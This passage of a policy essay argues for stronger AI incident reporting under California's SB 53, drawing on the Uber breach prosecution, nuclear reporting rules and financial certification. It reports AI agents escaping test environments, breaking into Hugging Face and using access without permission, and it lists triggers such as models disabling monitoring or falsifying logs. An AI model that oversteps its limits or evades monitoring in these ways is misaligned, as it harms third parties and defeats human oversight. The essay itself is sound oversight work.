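In November 2016 Sullivan testified under oath to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating an earlier data breach at Uber. Ten days later, hackers emailed him about a new breach, in which they had taken data on about 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber told the FTC about the breach a year later, after a new chief executive's team had investigated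 the payment.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. The judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, but warned that the next defendant in such a case should expect prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025.

Uber had paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with the states, and prosecutors agreed not to charge it. That was almost 3,000 times Sullivan's fine, but most executives would surely find a criminal trial more frightening than a settlement their employer pays. Personal liability can also lead colleagues to testify. An Uber lawyer who had worked on the confidentiality agreements testified against Sullivan in return for immunity.

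The Sullivan case is a limited precedent for AI. Sullivan hid a breach from an agency that was already investigating Uber. An executive does not commit obstruction by staying silent about an event that no law covers when the agency hasn't asked. Prosecutors may also settle for a convenient defendant. Evidence at the trial indicated that Uber's chief executive at the time had known about the payment, but prosecutors did not charge him.

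In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman, seeking to hold Altman personally liable and asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The lawsuit is about ChatGPT's effects on the public, so it gives executives a reason to make safer products but little reason to tell officials more.

### How harsh penalties can backfire

An executive who could go to prison for hiding an incident may prefer not to hear about incidents. Staff may discuss problems by phone and keep blunt judgments out of their messages. Managers may cut back on tests that could reveal something they would have to report.

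Lawyers can also take over the investigation of an accident. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, although it doesn't protect the underlying facts. A company can have its lawyers hire the investigators in the hope that privilege will cover their findings. This doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it an outside firm's report on its data breach. After that ruling, a cautious lawyer might ask the next investigator for an oral briefing instead of a written report.

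This is a serious objection because developers need the same records for their own safety work. If nobody writes down why a test continued after a warning, the team that runs the next test can't learn from the mistake.

A heavy penalty for knowing about a danger gives a company a reason not to look for it. The company has less reason to avoid finding out if the law instead punishes it for failing to report events that appear in its logs, provided it must keep the logs and check them. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of published documents for five years, but the Assembly committee's detailed summary of the bill mentions no similar duty for incident logs, which investigators would need more.

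Prison seems best reserved for people who deliberately conceal information or lie. An engineer who has only a few days to assess an ambiguous event should not have to fear prison for misjudging it.

### Triggers that staff can recognize

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The definition of a critical safety incident is the obvious place to start. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. Deception would also be enough to require a report, but developers would never need proof of deception before having to report an incident.

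More generally, they want the duty to depend on which information is most likely to change how officials or the public understand the risks. That includes unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. This standard picks out the right events, but it would still leave a developer to guess what officials would find surprising. A law could reduce the guesswork with a list of events that staff can check against their records:

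- An AI agent gets into a network, account or computer that its developer or the owner has not authorized it to use.
- Someone copies a model's weights without permission.
- A model switches off monitoring or puts false entries in a log.
- A model reaches a danger threshold in the developer's own published framework.

Nobody would have to determine what the model intended or how close it came to a catastrophe. The OpenAI team that saw an agent break the rules by accessing the internet in late May could have matched that event to the first item without consulting a lawyer.

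Some judgment would remain. A developer could give its agents very broad permission, which is why the first item also mentions the owner of the system. The last item depends on how a company words its own thresholds and measures its models against them, so Anthropic could still have argued about whether its research had sped up by a factor of two. A list can also miss accidents that nobody has thought of. Nuclear regulation deals with this by adding a general duty. The operator of an American nuclear plant must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public safety, if no other rule already covers it.

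### A short notice and then a full report

Nuclear plants also report events in two stages. The operator phones the commission within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and describes what it knows so far. It normally has 60 days to send a written report on the cause, the safety consequences, the corrective action and any similar earlier events at the plant. Reportable events include conditions that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if nothing went wrong. If the operator later finds that an event didn't meet the reporting criteria, it can retract the first notice.

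Letting companies retract a report is a good answer to the Frontier Model Forum's warning that short deadlines produce unreliable reports. A first notice doesn't have to be right about the cause, and a company that can withdraw it has less reason to delay it for legal review.

Suppose California had required OpenAI to give notice within 72 hours and a full report within 60 days of June 27, when its responders found the agents' message board. The notice would have been due on June 30, 11 days before agents broke into Hugging Face. The full report would have been due on August 26, the day OpenAI actually published its technical report.

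The notice might not have prevented the attack, since California's emergency office could have filed it unread or failed to see why a message board mattered. But a company would probably have someone senior approve a notice to the state, so preparing one could have alerted the leaders who handled OpenAI's July 5 incident, who did not know that the board existed.

Arnold and Llerena would allow more time to report many events, including ones like the attack on Hugging Face, so that engineers can concentrate on containing the problem. They also suggest a simple first notice in some cases. Their concern about distracting engineers applies much more to a full report than to a five-sentence notice, so there seems little reason to delay the notice.

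They also list questions that outsiders needed OpenAI to answer, and most of these could become fields on a form:

- How hard was it to escape from the test environment?
- What instructions and incentives did the models have, and which safeguards were off?
- How long did the company take to detect the incident and then to stop it?
- Had staff seen anything similar before?
- When did the company tell the people affected?
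- When will it restart the test, and what will it change first?

A developer can leave out an earlier warning when the law requires only "a short and plain statement". If the form includes a question about whether staff had seen anything similar, the developer must disclose the warning, leave the question unanswered or lie.

In the nuclear system, the commission stations its own inspectors at every operating plant, so an operator that stayed silent would run a high risk of being caught. A better reporting form can't provide that advantage.

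### Regular reports and required tests

A report due when a company releases a model comes at a bad time, because staff are rushing to finish and bad news could delay the launch. Arnold and Llerena favor reports at regular intervals, citing METR's argument that these save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a release. Regular reports also work for models that a developer never releases. California's summaries of risk from internal use already follow a regular schedule, but developers decide what they contain.

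If every developer had to answer the same questions each quarter, a developer with nothing to report would have to state that no listed event had occurred. A manager who wanted to hide an event would then have to sign a false statement, whereas today the manager can just send nothing. Officials would also be less likely to assume that a developer knew of no event because it reported none. Quarterly reports are too slow when an agent is attacking someone, so the 72-hour notice would still be needed.

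Regular reports would achieve little if developers could avoid bad results by not testing. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for risk assessments. A basic standard could require developers to test each new model for every kind of catastrophic risk named in the law, both before wide internal use and every three months after that. It could also require them to turn off the model's usual refusals for some tests and to monitor agents whenever they run. Skipping a test would then be a violation in itself.

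Writing the standard is the hard part, because officials know less about testing than developers do and models improve so quickly that a test can become too easy within months. A company could also train its models to do well on the official tests. It would be safer for the law to name the risks and the schedule and leave the choice of tests to an expert body that can change them often.

### Corrections and signatures

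Under SB 53, a developer "may" amend an incident report when it learns more. If the law said "must" and set a deadline of perhaps five working days, a developer would have to correct a reassuring first account soon after finding that it was wrong. The duty should also cover statements to legislators and voluntary briefings. For example, it would have applied to Anthropic's letter to Congress as soon as the company no longer believed what it had written about its model. The law should treat corrections leniently, or companies will make their first statements too vague to need correcting.

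Requiring a signature makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else reported the problem. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States to certify their financial reports. An executive who willfully certifies a false report risks a fine of up to $5 million and 20 years in prison. Convictions are hard to win, and in 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. But many companies now ask lower managers to sign their own statements before the chief executive signs.

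An AI law could copy this by requiring a named executive to certify, "I asked the heads of research, security and safety whether they knew of any reportable event, and this report includes every one they named." An executive who did not ask would be guilty, but one who asked and was not told about an event would not be.

### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to change SB 53, according to The Next Web. It had lobbied against the bill the year before. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer also asked the governor to let developers satisfy state law by following federal and international frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

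Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's new request that the law require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

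A duty to monitor would help address developers' failure to look for problems. OpenAI had not run its automated monitors on the tests that led to the attack, which would presumably have been a violation under its proposal. The word "could" also improves on present law by covering conduct that has not yet hurt anyone.

The request is narrow in other ways. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not an agent that took over OpenAI's own research computers, because no third party would be involved. An agent that defaced a public website might not qualify either, because it might not touch anything confidential. The passages that Engadget quotes also contain nothing about telling the state what the monitors find, so a developer could comply with them fully and leave officials no better informed.

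Monitoring may also get harder. According to Boone, California's complaint cites OpenAI research from around November that found more capable models are harder to supervise. A law that required only the monitors used in 2026 could soon be out of date.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported the accusation that the proposal would help OpenAI against its competitors. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, argued that OpenAI could absorb the cost more easily than smaller companies, so the rules might protect its lead. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards need substantial engineering work and computing power, and have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Since OpenAI was already paying for these measures, a law requiring other companies to do the same would add relatively little to its costs.

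That motive is plausible, but the burden would depend on who has to comply. The legislature could limit the duty to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as it did with the risk frameworks. Those developers would be large enough to afford monitoring, and a company that can't afford to monitor its agents probably shouldn't be testing their hacking ability. A rule can also be sensible even if the company proposing it expects to benefit.

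### Too many reports, at too high a cost

Wider triggers would produce more reports, some of them useless, as has happened in American finance. Banks, casinos, money-transfer services and others face large penalties for missing a suspicious transaction and almost none for reporting a harmless one. Together they send the government more than four million suspicious activity reports a year. Severe fines for missed AI incidents could likewise lead developers to report every failed login to be safe.

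The number of AI notices would start much lower. OpenAI told California's investigators about more than 80 losses of control. If ten developers each reported 80 such events a year, officials would receive 800 notices, or about three per working day. A small expert team could read those, although the number will grow as companies run more agents.

Full reports would be more expensive. If each took five people a month, at $50,000 per person, eighty would cost $20 million. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, so $20 million would be less than five hours of revenue. For a developer with revenue of $100 million it would be a fifth of the year's revenue, although a company that size would probably run fewer agents and have fewer incidents.

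Arnold and Llerena would set the threshold for reporting according to how much work the report takes. Almost any unexpected event could justify a ten-minute report, but only serious ones would justify a full investigation. If an agent used a password without permission and did nothing else, the developer could include the incident in a quarterly list, but if an agent broke into a hospital supplier, the developer would have to send a notice within 72 hours and file a full report. They would also let officials drop categories of events once they are well understood, since further reports would teach very little.

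New York's regulators can make rules directly, whereas California relies on recommendations to its legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The Assembly committee's analysis shows that those annual recommendations, due from January 2027, concern which models and developers the law covers, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. New York may therefore be able to correct its list of reportable incidents well before California does.
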